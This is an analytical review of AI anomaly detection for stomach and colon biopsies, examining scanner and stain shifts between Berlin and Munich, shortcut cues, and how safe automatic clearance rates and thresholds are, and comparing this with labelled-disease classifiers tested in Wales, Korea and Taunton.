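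Chai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation on the performance of pathology*, separated the effects of staining and scanner. For each of 14 kinds of soft-tissue tumour, they cut neighbouring slices from one block of tissue and sent one to each of 30 British hospital laboratories for staining. They then scanned the slides on three scanners. The slices were nearly identical, so any difference in colour came from the laboratory or the scanner. The slides' colours grouped mostly by scanner.

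Two of those scanners are the types used in Berlin (3DHistech Pannoramic 1000) and Munich (Leica Aperio GT 450). Chai and colleagues also trained tumour classifiers on 3DHistech scans and tested them on Aperio scans, the same change of scanner as from Berlin to Munich. Four of the seven models did noticeably worse than with classifiers trained on Aperio scans, while two others, TITAN and UNI-v2, still did well.

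With nearest-neighbour scoring, another laboratory's stain can move a healthy patch away from all the stored Berlin patches and so raise its score. The effect on outlier exposure is less predictable. The frequent and auxiliary training slides came from the same laboratory, so the stain was of little use for telling them apart. Munich's stain and scanner appear in neither set, so they could raise or lower a score.

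Such a shift can leave the AUROC unchanged. Suppose two Berlin slides with frequent findings score 0.30 and 0.40, two with infrequent findings score 0.60 and 0.70, and the threshold is 0.50. If Munich's scanner adds 0.25 to every score, similar slides there score 0.55, 0.65, 0.85 and 0.95. The AUROC is 100% in both hospitals, but the Berlin threshold would flag every Munich slide, including those with frequent findings. The preprint gives AUROCs for Munich but applies thresholds only to Berlin slides, so it is unclear whether a threshold chosen in one hospital would work in the other.

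Classifiers can do much worse on slides from another laboratory. *Accurate diagnosis of lymphoma on whole-slide histopathology images using deep learning*, an older study of lymph nodes, trained classifiers on slides from one laboratory to distinguish follicular lymphoma from harmless enlargement of the follicles. The AUROC was 100% on slides from that laboratory and 63–69% on slides from elsewhere. An uncertainty threshold that rejected at most 10% of predictions on the laboratory's own slides rejected more than half of those on outside slides. High uncertainty can therefore warn that a slide comes from another laboratory, but a pathologist using it to look for unusual diseases would mostly get false alarms.

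### The Munich slides

The Munich slides date from 2020 to 2023. The team scored them with all five models from the Berlin cross-validation and averaged the AUROCs.

The two hospitals supplied different mixes of disease, which makes the raw figures hard to compare. Cancers, which the model detects best, make up 24 of the 28 infrequent stomach slides from Munich (86%), compared with 60% in Berlin. If the model had done as well on cancers and on other findings as it did in Berlin, its stomach AUROC would have gone up:

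0.86 × 97.7 + 0.14 × 91 = 96.8%

| | Stomach | Colon |
|---|---|---|
| Munich slides with frequent findings | 164 | 63 |
| Munich slides with infrequent findings | 28 | 94 |
| AUROC in Berlin | 95.0% | 91.0% |
| AUROC expected in Munich from its share of cancers | 96.8% | 91.1% |
| Actual AUROC in Munich | 94.5% | 85.9% |

On this estimate, the model lost about two points on the stomach and five on the colon. The stomach loss could easily be chance. With the standard deviation of 15 points assumed for Berlin, the random error for 28 infrequent slides is 15 / √28 = 2.8 points. The colon loss is less likely to be chance, but its size is uncertain because there were only 63 frequent slides.

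Some of the colon loss may come from low-grade adenomas, which the model did not train on. They make up 56% of the frequent colon slides from Munich but only 32% of those from Berlin. They would explain the whole five-point drop only if the AUROC against them were about 21 points lower than against the other frequent findings (5.1 / 0.24). That gap seems too large for slides that the team describes as low-scoring, so the change of hospital probably contributed too.

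The team also affected the result by excluding slides with pronounced tears of a kind that did not occur in Berlin, whether the finding was frequent or infrequent. The preprint does not give the number of excluded slides. A hospital using the system could not ignore its torn slides, so it might get more false alarms than the test suggests, or need separate software to catch damaged tissue.

The team also graded inflammation in the Munich colon slides from 0 to 3 and matched the levels to Berlin's. This helps isolate the effect of the hospital, since severe colitis is presumably easier to detect than mild colitis. But it makes the figure less useful for predicting how well the AI would work on Munich's own patients, whose colitis may be milder or more severe.

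### Random colours and altered copies

The team evened out the stain, changed colours at random during training, and averaged over ten altered copies of each patch to cope with differences between laboratories. The table gives slide AUROCs in per cent from a single split of the Berlin data, so the final version is slightly below the five-model average in Munich.

| Version | Stomach, Berlin | Stomach, Munich | Colon, Berlin | Colon, Munich |
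|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final version, ten copies | 94.40 | 93.07 | 91.49 | 84.58 |
| Five copies | 94.47 | 92.49 | 91.54 | 84.77 |
| No averaging | 94.66 | 87.59 | 91.09 | 82.24 |
| Weaker changes in training | 95.02 | 91.42 | 91.55 | 85.60 |
| Only random crops in training | 95.77 | 90.51 | 91.16 | 82.57 |

Averaging over ten copies raised the AUROC on Munich's stomach slides by 5.5 points, which cut the number of wrongly ranked pairs by 44%, but it made almost no difference in Berlin. A team that tested only on Berlin slides might have dropped the averaging to save computing time, since scoring ten copies takes about ten times as much work.

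The gain probably arises because the slide score uses only the highest-scoring tenth of patches. If a foreign stain makes patch scores erratic, that tenth will include many ordinary patches that scored too high by chance. Suppose every patch on a healthy slide should score 0.30, but random errors have a standard deviation of 0.10. The top tenth will then average about 0.48. Averaging each patch's score over ten copies with independent errors cuts the standard deviation to about 0.03 and the top tenth's average to about 0.36. Five copies already cut that average to about 0.38, which fits the small gain from adding another five.

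The colour changes in training helped too. The strongest changes gained 2.6 points over random crops on Munich's stomach slides, but weaker changes did a point better on its colon slides. If the team used these results to choose the final version, Munich was not a fully independent test, though they evidently did not just pick the version with the best colon result.

The autoencoder, already weak in Berlin, was close to chance in Munich, with an AUROC of 55.12% for the stomach and 55.54% for the colon.

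Dippel and colleagues also say that stain normalisation, which evens out the colours, is critical for use in other hospitals. Their evidence for this is weak, because every version in the training comparison used it. *AI-assisted histomorphological stratification of endometrial cancer*, a 2026 study that classified womb cancers into molecular subtypes, tested a different normalisation method. With embeddings from CTransPath, that method lowered the AUROC on 289 outside cases from 75.3% to 70.1%. The method Dippel's team used may still help, but they would need to test their system without it to know.

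### Did slide age help in Berlin?

All the Berlin slides of frequent findings date from 2020 and 2021, but 74 of the 200 slides of infrequent diseases came from archives going back to 2000. If old slides get higher scores because their dyes have faded, the model will seem better at finding disease than it is.

Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, show how misleading such a mixture can be. They combined 2,597 older chest X-rays, none showing COVID-19, with 535 from a newer collection that included patients with the disease. A classifier built on a pretrained network reached an accuracy of 88.6%, averaged over the two classes. It classified every X-ray in the older collection correctly, but its accuracy within the newer one was only 75.2%, and it wrongly flagged 40% of the patients there who didn't have COVID-19.

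For the biopsies, we can put a limit on how much age could have helped. Suppose the archive slides are split evenly between the organs, so that 37 of the 100 infrequent slides for each organ are old, and that all 37 outranked every frequent slide purely because of their age. To produce the published AUROCs, the other 63 would still have to average:

Stomach: (95.04 − 37) / 0.63 = 92.1%

Colon: (91.01 − 37) / 0.63 = 85.7%

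Slide age could therefore have added at most about three points for the stomach and five for the colon. The effect is probably much smaller, since many of the old slides show obvious disease and some of the "archive" slides may be recent. However, the preprint does not give the split between organs, and an uneven split would allow a larger effect in one organ.

The Munich test helps here because its frequent and infrequent slides come from the same four-year period. The high stomach AUROC there suggests that slide age was not important for that organ. The colon result is less reassuring. We would expect its five-point drop if slide age had helped a lot in Berlin, although the adenomas and the new scanner could also explain it.

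The auxiliary slides could have made the problem worse if many of them were older than the frequent slides, because the model could then have learned that faded dye indicates an anomaly. The preprint does not give their dates. The random colour changes would have made this cue less reliable, but may not have removed it.

The team could settle most of this with slides they already have, by calculating the AUROC for only the 126 slides of infrequent diseases from 2020 and 2021. They could also score healthy tissue on the archive slides. If it scored higher than healthy tissue on recent slides, slide age would be a likely cause.

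### Did artefacts raise the scores?

Pen marks, blurred areas and damaged tissue can also look anomalous. The team outlined these artefacts on the infrequent Berlin slides and compared their patches with patches of frequent findings:

| Patches | Stomach AUROC | Colon AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Disease | 91.37% | 90.47% |
| Artefacts | 75.64% | 80.89% |

Dippel and colleagues conclude that artefacts had no major influence on the results, because artefacts scored lower than disease. They also observed that the heatmaps often marked artefacts only partly or not at all.

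The conclusion is plausible, but these figures do not establish it. An AUROC of 80.89% means that a colon artefact scores higher than a patch with a frequent finding about four times in five, so the model reacts to artefacts. Suppose the top 100 patches of a healthy slide average 0.30. If pen marks scoring 0.90 replaced 30 of them, the slide's score would rise to about 0.48.

Artefacts could raise or lower the AUROC, depending on which slides have more of them. If they are equally common on frequent and infrequent slides, they mostly add noise and make the model look worse. If pathologists tended to mark unusual slides with a pen, or if the archive slides were more damaged, artefacts would make the model look better. The team outlined artefacts only on the infrequent slides, so the preprint doesn't show which slides have more.

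The patch results for disease are better evidence that the model detects real changes in tissue, because they use only areas that a pathologist outlined as abnormal. A pen mark elsewhere on the slide cannot raise them. A more direct check would be to remove the outlined artefacts and recalculate the slide scores. If the AUROC hardly changed, the paper's conclusion would be much stronger.

### Hospital signatures in other models

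Later research has found that many pathology AI systems are sensitive to which hospital a slide comes from. *Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pathology Whole-Slide Images* (Kahya, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Pocevičiūtė showing that existing detectors of unfamiliar tissue work less well on outside data. The Munich stomach result is encouraging by comparison.

The embeddings are one source of the problem. In *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025), De Jong and colleagues tested ten pathology foundation models, large networks pretrained on many tissue images. The team could predict the hospital from the embeddings more accurately than the tissue or cancer type. When classifiers built on these models made mistakes, they tended to confuse an image with images of other classes from the same hospital.

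Several members of the biopsy team then helped develop PathoROB, a public test of this weakness with about 100,000 patches from 34 medical centres. Its robustness index is based on two groups of each patch's nearest neighbours, those that share its biology but come from another hospital and those that share its hospital but not its biology. The index is the first group's share of the combined total, so 30 neighbours in the first group and 10 in the second give 30 / 40 = 0.75. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for prostate cancer models, the 20 models that the PathoROB team tested scored between 0.463 and 0.877.

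According to BIFOLD, simple classifiers could identify the source hospital from the models' embeddings with 88–98% accuracy. In one case, a model confidently labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal because it came from a hospital that the model associated with healthy tissue. Hospital-specific features in the embeddings can therefore lead to missed cancers as well as false alarms.

Differences in how hospitals make slides are a greater concern for nearest-neighbour scoring than for outlier exposure. If embeddings group mainly by hospital, a healthy patch from Munich may be further from healthy Berlin tissue than a diseased Berlin patch is. Outlier exposure can retrain the network to ignore these differences, provided that both the normal and outlier training sets come from the same laboratory.

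Developers have since reduced the problem considerably. In *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (November 2026), extra training raised the robustness index of every model tested by 0.048 to 0.366, and most of the models ended up near 0.9. On one collection of cancer slides, the training also made embeddings of the same class slightly less tightly grouped.

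### Right for the wrong reasons

A detector that gets good results within one hospital may be relying on an irrelevant cue. Researchers call such a model a "Clever Hans", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's body language. *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) reports this behaviour in every anomaly detector studied, at least in some cases. Combining several detectors reduced it, since they did not all rely on the same cues.

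Kauffmann and colleagues, who include three of the biopsy study's authors, later tested a simple nearest-neighbour detector on photographs of factory products. It missed only 4% of defects. They then improved the images by switching to a resizing method that smooths out jagged edges, and the detector missed 26%.

The detector had relied partly on very fine detail in the images, some of it irrelevant background. The new method removed much of this detail, so every product scored lower and many defective ones fell below the threshold. PatchCore, a more sophisticated detector that compares embeddings, also got worse.

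Something similar could happen with biopsies if a laboratory replaced its scanner or updated the software that shrinks scans to 20x magnification. Pathologists would easily notice a sudden rise in false alarms, but a fall in scores would be more dangerous because the system would flag fewer slides and might seem to be working better.

A laboratory could check whether a model reacts to how slides are made by rescoring a fixed set of slides with known diagnoses after every change of equipment. *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation in computational pathology* (Schoenpflug, van den Berg and colleagues, 2026) describes how to alter the stain in digital images by known amounts and measure how a model's performance changes. A laboratory could use this method to test a model before its own stain drifts.

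Training on some local slides would probably also help. The best models in the soft-tissue tumour study lost 6–10% of their accuracy on slides stained in other hospitals. Adding 121 outside slides to the 835 used for training recovered much of the loss. A hospital adopting the biopsy system could likewise add slides of its own frequent findings, but it should also add auxiliary slides from its own laboratory. Otherwise the model could learn to give low scores to anything with the local stain, including cancer.

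## How many biopsies could be cleared without a pathologist?

*AI-based Anomaly Detection for Clinical-Grade Histopathological Diagnostics* estimates that if a laboratory accepted missing one infrequent finding in 100, the model could clear about half of the stomach slides with frequent findings, but only one in 20 of the colon slides with frequent findings. Excluding two conditions that the model detects badly raises the colon estimate to about half.

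### From a score to a decision

To clear slides automatically, a laboratory sends those that score above its threshold to a pathologist, and the software clears the rest. For a sensitivity of 99% on 100 infrequent slides, the threshold goes just above the lowest-scoring of the 100, so that the model misses only that one. The share of frequent slides below the threshold is the work saved. Dippel and colleagues report these shares for Berlin:

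| Sensitivity | Stomach | Colon | Colon without pseudomelanosis and spirochaetosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 36.2% | 4.21% | 22.29% |
| 99% | 51.91% | 4.99% | 49.46% |
| 95% | 72.93% | 38.2% | 85.22% |

If scores were random, a frequent slide would have a 1 in 101 chance of scoring below all 100 infrequent ones. Random scoring would therefore clear about 1% of frequent slides at 100% sensitivity, 2% at 99% and 6% at 95%. The stomach results are far better, but the first two colon results, 4.21% and 4.99%, are only a few points better.

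The colon result can be this poor despite an AUROC of 91% because the AUROC averages over all the infrequent slides, while clearance at high sensitivity depends almost entirely on the few that score lowest. Allowing one miss instead of none adds less than a percentage point to the colon share, but allowing five adds another 33 points, so a handful of diseased slides with very low scores are keeping the threshold low.

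### Shares of which slides?

The preprint's results section gives these figures as shares of "cases", which could mean all slides or only those with frequent findings. The discussion section refers to "biopsies with frequent findings", which fits the second meaning, and the arithmetic supports it too. The 51.91% figure doesn't correspond to a whole number of slides out of either the 961 frequent stomach slides or all 1,061, so it is presumably an average over the five cross-validation models. Each model scored about 192 frequent slides and the 100 infrequent ones. At 95% sensitivity, a model could clear at most 197 of these 292 slides, or 67.5%. The published 72.93% is higher, so it must be a share of the frequent slides alone.

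Graham, Minhas and colleagues (2023), in *Screening of normal endoscopic large bowel biopsies with interpretable graph learning*, describe software that cleared about 55% of normal colon slides at 99% sensitivity. Because many of the slides were abnormal, this was between 13% and 32% of all slides in their four collections. They targeted 99% partly because pathologists' own diagnoses are imperfect, and partly because British guidelines for breast biopsy screening expect that level.

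### What would happen to 10,000 biopsies?

The adjustment is small for the anomaly detector if frequent findings make up 90% of the workload. Suppose a laboratory receives 10,000 stomach biopsies, 1,000 of them with infrequent findings, and sets the threshold for 99% sensitivity. The software clears 51.91% of the 9,000 frequent biopsies (about 4,670) and misses 10 of the 1,000 infrequent ones, so it clears about 47% of the total. For 10,000 colon biopsies with the same mix, it clears only about 450 frequent ones and also misses 10 infrequent ones.

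| Organ and sensitivity | Frequent biopsies cleared | Infrequent findings missed | Share of all biopsies cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stomach, 100% | 3,258 | 0 | 32.6% |
| Stomach, 99% | 4,672 | 10 | 46.8% |
| Stomach, 95% | 6,564 | 50 | 66.1% |
| Colon, 100% | 379 | 0 | 3.8% |
| Colon, 99% | 449 | 10 | 4.6% |
| Colon, 95% | 3,438 | 50 | 34.9% |

At 99% sensitivity, about one in 470 cleared stomach biopsies has an infrequent finding, compared with one in 46 cleared colon biopsies. Lowering the colon sensitivity to 95% improves the colon figure to one in 70, but the software misses five times as many patients. The negative predictive value, which is the share of cleared biopsies without an infrequent finding, can therefore rise even when the software misses more patients.

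### Is it fair to leave out two conditions?

Excluding pseudomelanosis coli and intestinal spirochaetosis raises the share of colon biopsies that could be cleared without a pathologist at 99% sensitivity from 4.99% to 49.46%. The two conditions account for only six of the 100 infrequent colon slides. Dippel and colleagues justify the exclusion by noting that pseudomelanosis has no clinical significance and that even trained pathologists usually need special stains to detect spirochaetosis.

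The first reason is good. The second explains why spirochaetosis is hard to find but doesn't make missing it acceptable, since some patients with symptoms benefit from treatment. It may even be a reason not to exclude the condition, because a pathologist who suspects the infection can order the stain, but nobody will order it for a slide the software has cleared.

The exclusion also seems to match the model's failures better than it matches any clinical rule. The team says that collagenous and lymphocytic colitis also need special stains, but kept both in the Berlin calculation. For Munich, which had no spirochaetosis slides, it reports a separate AUROC that excludes pseudomelanosis and collagenous colitis, the second of which is treatable.

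A laboratory would still receive biopsies with the diseases excluded from the calculation. The threshold that clears 49.46% of frequent colon slides misses about one of the 94 remaining infrequent slides and up to six of the excluded ones. Its sensitivity for all 100 slides was therefore roughly 93–95%, not 99%. The lower figure assumes that it misses all six excluded slides, and the upper one follows because the model cleared only 38.2% of frequent slides at 95% sensitivity on the full set. In the example of 10,000 colon biopsies, this threshold would clear about 4,450 frequent ones and miss between 50 and 70 infrequent findings, most of them pseudomelanosis or spirochaetosis.

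Many laboratories might accept that trade-off if every missed case were pseudomelanosis. A fairer calculation would exclude only pseudomelanosis, but the preprint does not give a clearance rate for this. It would be better still to exclude a list of harmless findings agreed before the test.

### Why 100% sensitivity is not a guarantee

The preprint describes setting the threshold "to achieve" 100% sensitivity on the Berlin slides and mentions no separate slides for choosing it. The team apparently chose the threshold and measured the sensitivity on the same 100 slides of infrequent diseases per organ. If so, the absence of misses is not evidence that the model detects these diseases well, because any model, even one that scores at random, reaches 100% sensitivity if the threshold is set below its lowest-scoring diseased slide.

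The next diseased slide could score lower still. If it comes from the same mix of diseases, it is equally likely to take any of the 101 places in the ranking, so it has a 1 in 101 chance of coming last and being missed. For the 10,000 biopsies, the zeros in the table should be about 10. By the same reasoning, the threshold that missed one slide in 100 would miss about 20 in 1,000 new diseased slides.

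A fresh set of 100 diseased slides would be a real test, but a system that caught all 100 could still plausibly have a sensitivity as low as 0.05^(1/100), or 97%, by the same calculation used for a single disease. That would mean 30 missed findings in the example. Medical researchers approximate this calculation with the rule of three. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* explains that if none of n patients in a trial had a particular side effect, the upper limit for its true rate is about 3/n. Showing that a system misses fewer than one infrequent finding in 1,000 would therefore take about 3,000 such findings without a miss. A laboratory where 10% of biopsies have infrequent findings would need to test about 30,000 biopsies to get that many.

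These limits also assume that future slides resemble the tested ones. A breast pathology model, BRAVE, missed some cancers when its thresholds were applied to cases from other hospitals. In *A Breast Vision Pathology Foundation Model for Real-world Clinical Utility*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) chose thresholds at which BRAVE cleared no cancers in their own test cases, and kept them fixed. On frozen sections, which pathologists read while the patient is still in surgery, BRAVE cleared 68 of 101 cases without missing a cancer. At three other hospitals, it cleared 1,062 of 1,994 cases, and about 12 of the cleared cases were malignant.

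Zero errors in 68 cleared cases is compatible with an error rate of about 4%. The result was worse in a prospective test on ordinary breast biopsies, where 4.7% of the cleared cases, or about one in 21, were malignant. Xu and colleagues call this safe exclusion, a description that is hard to accept for cases that no pathologist would otherwise review. BRAVE is a different kind of system and breast biopsies have a different mix of diseases, so these rates do not apply to gut biopsies.

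### A cleared biopsy still needs a diagnosis

A low anomaly score means a slide resembles the frequent findings, but does not indicate which one. The slide could show a low-grade colon adenoma, which may need follow-up, or bacterial gastritis, which doctors often treat with antibiotics. Reporting only "not anomalous" would be useless to the treating doctor, and reporting "normal" would often be wrong.

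If the frequent findings occurred in the same proportions as in Berlin and the software cleared each at the same rate, the 4,672 stomach biopsies cleared in the example would include about 1,120 with normal tissue and 550 with bacterial gastritis. The 449 colon biopsies would include about 140 low-grade adenomas. The real mix would differ because the model probably gives some frequent findings lower scores than others.

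Dippel and colleagues therefore suggest adding a second model, trained on labelled examples, to name the common finding, though they did not test this combination. The anomaly detector would first send suspicious slides to a pathologist, and the second model would classify the rest. This would avoid much of the trouble ordinary classifiers have with diseases they weren't trained to recognise, because most of those diseases would never reach the second model.

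The second model would also make mistakes. If it named 95% of the 4,672 cleared stomach findings correctly, about 230 patients would get the wrong report, compared with 10 whose infrequent disease the first model missed. The laboratory could send slides with uncertain results to a pathologist, but if those were 20% of the cleared slides, the share of biopsies reported automatically would fall from 47% to about 37%.

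The second model might not catch the 10 missed patients either. If a lymphoma scores low, it is probably because it looks like gastritis, and the second model might then report gastritis with high confidence.

### A quarter to a third of cases?

In LMU's October 2024 announcement, Klauschen estimated that AI could automatically diagnose "around a quarter to a third of cases". According to the preprint, the system could handle up to a third of biopsies with frequent findings "without the risk of missing" less frequent diseases.

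At 100% sensitivity, the stomach result is 36.2% of frequent biopsies, or 32.6% of all biopsies, so a third is a fair summary. The colon result is close to a quarter (22.29%) only if pseudomelanosis and spirochaetosis are excluded. Weighting the two organs by their number of frequent slides gives a combined figure of 29% with that exclusion and 20% without it. The estimate therefore depends on the more favourable colon figure and on a second model that the study did not include. The claim of no risk is wrong because the threshold was chosen on 100 slides.

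LMU's wording also does not make clear how much the AI would do alone. In one version of the announcement, pathologists must confirm the diseases the AI identifies, while in another version from LMU, they must confirm all findings. If a pathologist confirms everything, any saving has to come from faster reading, which the study did not measure.

Clearing a third of slides would probably save less than a third of a pathologist's time, because the cleared slides are likely to be the easiest. Suppose each cleared slide would have taken one minute to read and each of the others takes four. Clearing 33 of 100 slides would then save 33 of 301 minutes, or 11%.

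The share of patients cleared may also be lower than the share of slides cleared, because a patient's case needs no pathologist only if the software clears every slide. According to *Morphology signal in whole slide image foundation models can automatically triage slides* (Sinha, Yadav and colleagues, 2026), examinations for cancer typically produce several slides per patient, although many published datasets assume one. If the software clears 51.91% of frequent slides and a patient has three, the chance that it clears all three is between 14% (if the scores are independent) and 52% (if they always agree). Having several slides could also make the system safer, because it would miss a disease visible on all of them only if it cleared them all.

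### Ordering the worklist and giving a second look

Even without clearing any biopsies, a laboratory with a backlog could use the anomaly scores to decide which ones a pathologist reads first. This needs no threshold, and the AUROC directly indicates the benefit. In a backlog of 1,000 biopsies, 900 of them with frequent findings, a pathologist reading in random order would read 450 of those 900, on average, before reaching a given biopsy with an infrequent finding. With the Berlin AUROCs, that number would fall to about 45 for the stomach and 81 for the colon.

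If scores only set the order in which pathologists read biopsies, a low score would cause a delay instead of a missed diagnosis. The delay could still be serious if new biopsies with higher scores kept arriving, so the laboratory would need a maximum waiting time. In *Artificial intelligence-based triage of large bowel biopsies can improve workflow*, Mayall, Goodhead and colleagues (2023) tested whether this approach was feasible on a backlog at a British hospital, using a classifier trained on named findings.

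Alternatively, pathologists could read low-scoring biopsies through a faster route. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) proposes this for lung biopsies. Its system would have marked 68.8% of them as suitable for fast-track reporting, but every case would still have had the usual sign-out. *Number of intraepithelial lymphocytes and presence of a subepithelial band*, a study of normal colon tissue, also proposes that a pathologist check the software's result at first, with automatic reporting as a final step that needs much larger datasets.

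The software could also recheck cases after the pathologist has reported them. Ko, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Improving quality control in the routine practice for histopathological interpretation*, developed a daily check of this kind for stomach and colon biopsies in Korea. Rechecking can catch human errors, but it adds work. Suppose pathologists had mistaken 10 of the 1,000 infrequent stomach findings for frequent ones. At the threshold for 95% sensitivity, the software would flag nine or ten of these errors along with about 2,440 correct reports, so a pathologist would reread roughly 250 slides for each error found. The number of slides per error could be higher, because findings that pathologists overlook are probably subtler than average.

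Xu and colleagues needed far fewer rereads per error found in a simulated second reading of breast biopsies for oestrogen receptors. Rereading 74 biopsies would have found 22 tumours wrongly called negative at first, or one for every 3.4 rereads. But roughly a quarter of the negative results in that test were wrong. A stomach laboratory with only 10 errors among about 9,000 reports would need a much higher threshold to keep the rereading manageable, and would catch fewer of the errors.

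## How do systems trained on named diseases perform on the same kinds of biopsy?

AI systems trained on named diseases can be very accurate at detecting those diseases. In a 2026 study in Wales, one system flagged all 40 cancers and near-cancers among 848 stomach cases, with few false alarms. These systems do much worse on diseases they weren't trained on, and most studies barely test for this.

Pathologists label examples of each named disease, often by outlining areas on slides, and a network learns from these examples. Laboratories can use such a system to sort biopsies before anyone reads them or to check finished reports.

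### The Welsh stomach study

*Artificial Intelligence-Based Triage and Diagnostic Support for Gastric Biopsies* (Aslam, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) tested Ibex Gastric, made by the Israeli company Ibex Medical Analytics. The system's training set had 1.73 million labelled patches from 4,273 slides, with extra examples of rare conditions. The labels came from 31 senior pathologists in 12 laboratories and covered 87 kinds of tissue change, grouped into 34 classes.

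Three of the regional health boards that run the National Health Service (NHS) in Wales uploaded 982 consecutive cases between March and June 2025. The team excluded 134 that were not stomach tissue, which left 848. It had already set an alert threshold for each condition using 150 other cases from the same health boards, and did not change it. That makes the test fairer than choosing thresholds on the test slides, as Dippel and colleagues apparently did for their clearance rates.

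Pathologists wrote their reports without the software. The team then compared the software's findings with the reports, and at least two expert pathologists settled any disagreement.

| Finding | Cases | Flagged | Sensitivity | Specificity | Correct alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer or high-grade dysplasia | 40 | 40 | 100% | 97.2% | 63.5% |
| Low-grade dysplasia or adenoma | 12 | 12 | 100% | 98.0% | 41.4% |
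| Intestinal metaplasia | 98 | 93 | 94.9% | 98.5% | 89.4% |
| Neuroendocrine tumour | 2 | 2 | – | – | – |
| Low-grade lymphoma | 4 | 3 | – | – | – |

Dysplasia is abnormal growth that can turn into cancer. In intestinal metaplasia, the stomach lining comes to resemble the intestine's, which raises the risk of cancer. The cancer group had only 40 cases, so the true sensitivity for cancer could plausibly be as low as 91%. For low-grade dysplasia, it could be as low as 76%. The three health boards used the same model of scanner, but their rates of false cancer alerts ranged from 1.5% to 5.9% of cases without cancer.

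The software found eight lesions that pathologists had missed. Seven were small areas of intestinal metaplasia. The eighth was a stomach cancer that a pathologist had reported as a benign ulcer. The software's high cancer score led a senior pathologist to look again, and an extra stain confirmed the cancer.

The software detected intestinal metaplasia about as well as the pathologists did. It found 93 of the 98 cases and the pathologists found 91. The software and the pathologists missed different cases, which is a good argument for using both.

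However, nobody rechecked the cases where the software and the report agreed, so a lesion that both missed counted as absent. We can estimate how many cases of metaplasia this might involve. Both found 86, the software alone found 7 and the pathologists alone found 5. If their misses were independent, the number that both missed would be about:

5 × 7 / 86 = 0.4

The real number is probably higher, because a tiny area is hard for both to find. The experts who settled disagreements also knew what the software had flagged, which may have influenced them.

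### Would patients have had their results sooner?

After pathologists had read the biopsies, Aslam and colleagues simulated using the software to change the reading order. Six of the 40 cases in the cancer group had been in the routine queue, where the median wait was 14 to 26 working days, depending on the health board. The software flagged all six, so a laboratory could have moved them to the front.

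It would also have moved up 45 routine cases with other listed findings and 15 false alarms, bringing the total to 66 of the 361 routine cases (18%). Across both queues, 39 of the 848 cases (4.6%) were false alarms. That seems manageable, since a false alarm only means that a pathologist reads a biopsy earlier than necessary.

The software would save less time than the full published waits, which run from biopsy to final report. It can only start once the laboratory has prepared and scanned the slide.

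The effect on pathologists' workload is unknown. Health Technology Wales' *AI-assisted pathology to triage suspected gastric cancer biopsies* (2025), a briefing written during the project, lists pathologist time saved and a survey of pathologists among the project's main objectives, but Aslam and colleagues report neither.

### What happened to diseases outside the list?

The Welsh study offers little evidence on how the software handles unlisted diseases, because it measured accuracy only for listed conditions. Suppose five of the 848 patients had an unlisted disease and the software flagged none of them. A pathologist would call these five misses, but the published figures would count them as correct results in the specificity, and the sensitivity would not change.

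The most informative case was a mucosa-associated lymphoid tissue (MALT) lymphoma, a slow-growing type, that had come back after treatment. The software did not raise its lymphoma alert, even though low-grade lymphoma was on its list of diseases. However, it gave the area a 93% score for carcinoma, a different type of cancer, and its heatmap highlighted the right tissue. Software that names the wrong disease can still direct a pathologist to the right tissue if the actual disease resembles another dangerous disease on the list.

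Aslam and colleagues say this prevented a miss, but the lymphoma is not among the eight findings that pathologists had overlooked. Their claim that the software prioritised 100% of cancers leaves out the four low-grade lymphomas. If we include them and count only alerts with the right name, the software caught 43 of 44 cancers.

In a Korean study, Ko and colleagues trained their software to sort stomach and colon biopsies into malignant, dysplasia and negative. They had first tried a fourth class for everything else, including neuroendocrine tumours and low-grade lymphomas, but dropped it because such a mixed class made the software less accurate.

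They then ran the software for three months on 26,133 slides that pathologists had already reported. The table shows its results for carcinomas, which were on its list, and for three kinds of growth that were not.

| Pathologist's diagnosis | Slides | Called negative |
|---|---|---|
| Carcinoma | 92 | 0 |
| Neuroendocrine tumour | 16 | 11 |
| Growth beneath the colon lining | 21 | 19 |
| Suspected MALT lymphoma | 1 | 1 |

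The software called none of the carcinomas negative, but it called 31 of the 38 other growths negative. Some of the growths beneath the lining may have been harmless, but anomaly detection is meant to prevent misses like these. Of the five neuroendocrine tumours that the software called malignant, four seem to have been caught by chance, because it was reacting to nearby inflammation. The published accuracy of 90.29% excludes the 16 neuroendocrine slides.

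### What labelled training does well

The Korean system was still useful. Pathologists reread 814 slides, mostly ones where the software disagreed with the report, and corrected eight reports. In two cases, the pathologist had overlooked a fragment of rectal cancer. The corrections took an average of 3.4 days and were finished before the patients received their results.

An anomaly detector would probably have missed about half of these errors. In four of the seven that Ko and colleagues describe in detail, a low-grade adenoma was overlooked in a colon biopsy, left out of the report, added to it by mistake or swapped with another specimen. The Berlin and Munich model is supposed to give low scores to both low-grade adenomas and hyperplastic polyps, so it could not have detected a report that gave the wrong one.

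Few disagreements between the software and the pathologist are due to an error by the pathologist. Health Technology Wales summarises a larger follow-up by Yoo and colleagues in 2024, in which the software checked more than half a million slides and disagreed with the pathologist on 7.7% of them. Pathologists examined 454 of the disagreements in more detail, and 25 (5.5%) were true misdiagnoses.

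Smaller hospitals can also build systems trained on labelled images. Mayall and colleagues built one at Musgrove Park Hospital in Taunton, England, for £14,800 plus staff time. A pathologist first labelled 2,281 image tiles. The pathologist's colleagues then corrected the software's mistakes as they reported cases, at about five seconds per tile, and the set grew to 4,950 tiles.

The Taunton software detected adenomas and cancers of the large bowel with a sensitivity of 97.56% and a specificity of 93.02%. For any significant finding, including inflammation and other polyps, sensitivity was 95.65% and specificity was 92.96%.

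Unlike the Welsh team, Mayall and colleagues changed the order in which pathologists read the biopsies. During two periods of staff shortage, the software sorted odd-numbered cases, while even-numbered ones followed the usual route. Patients with adenomas, cancers or inflammation got their results significantly sooner if the software had sorted their biopsies. This is better evidence of a practical benefit than the Welsh simulation, though it comes from only one hospital.

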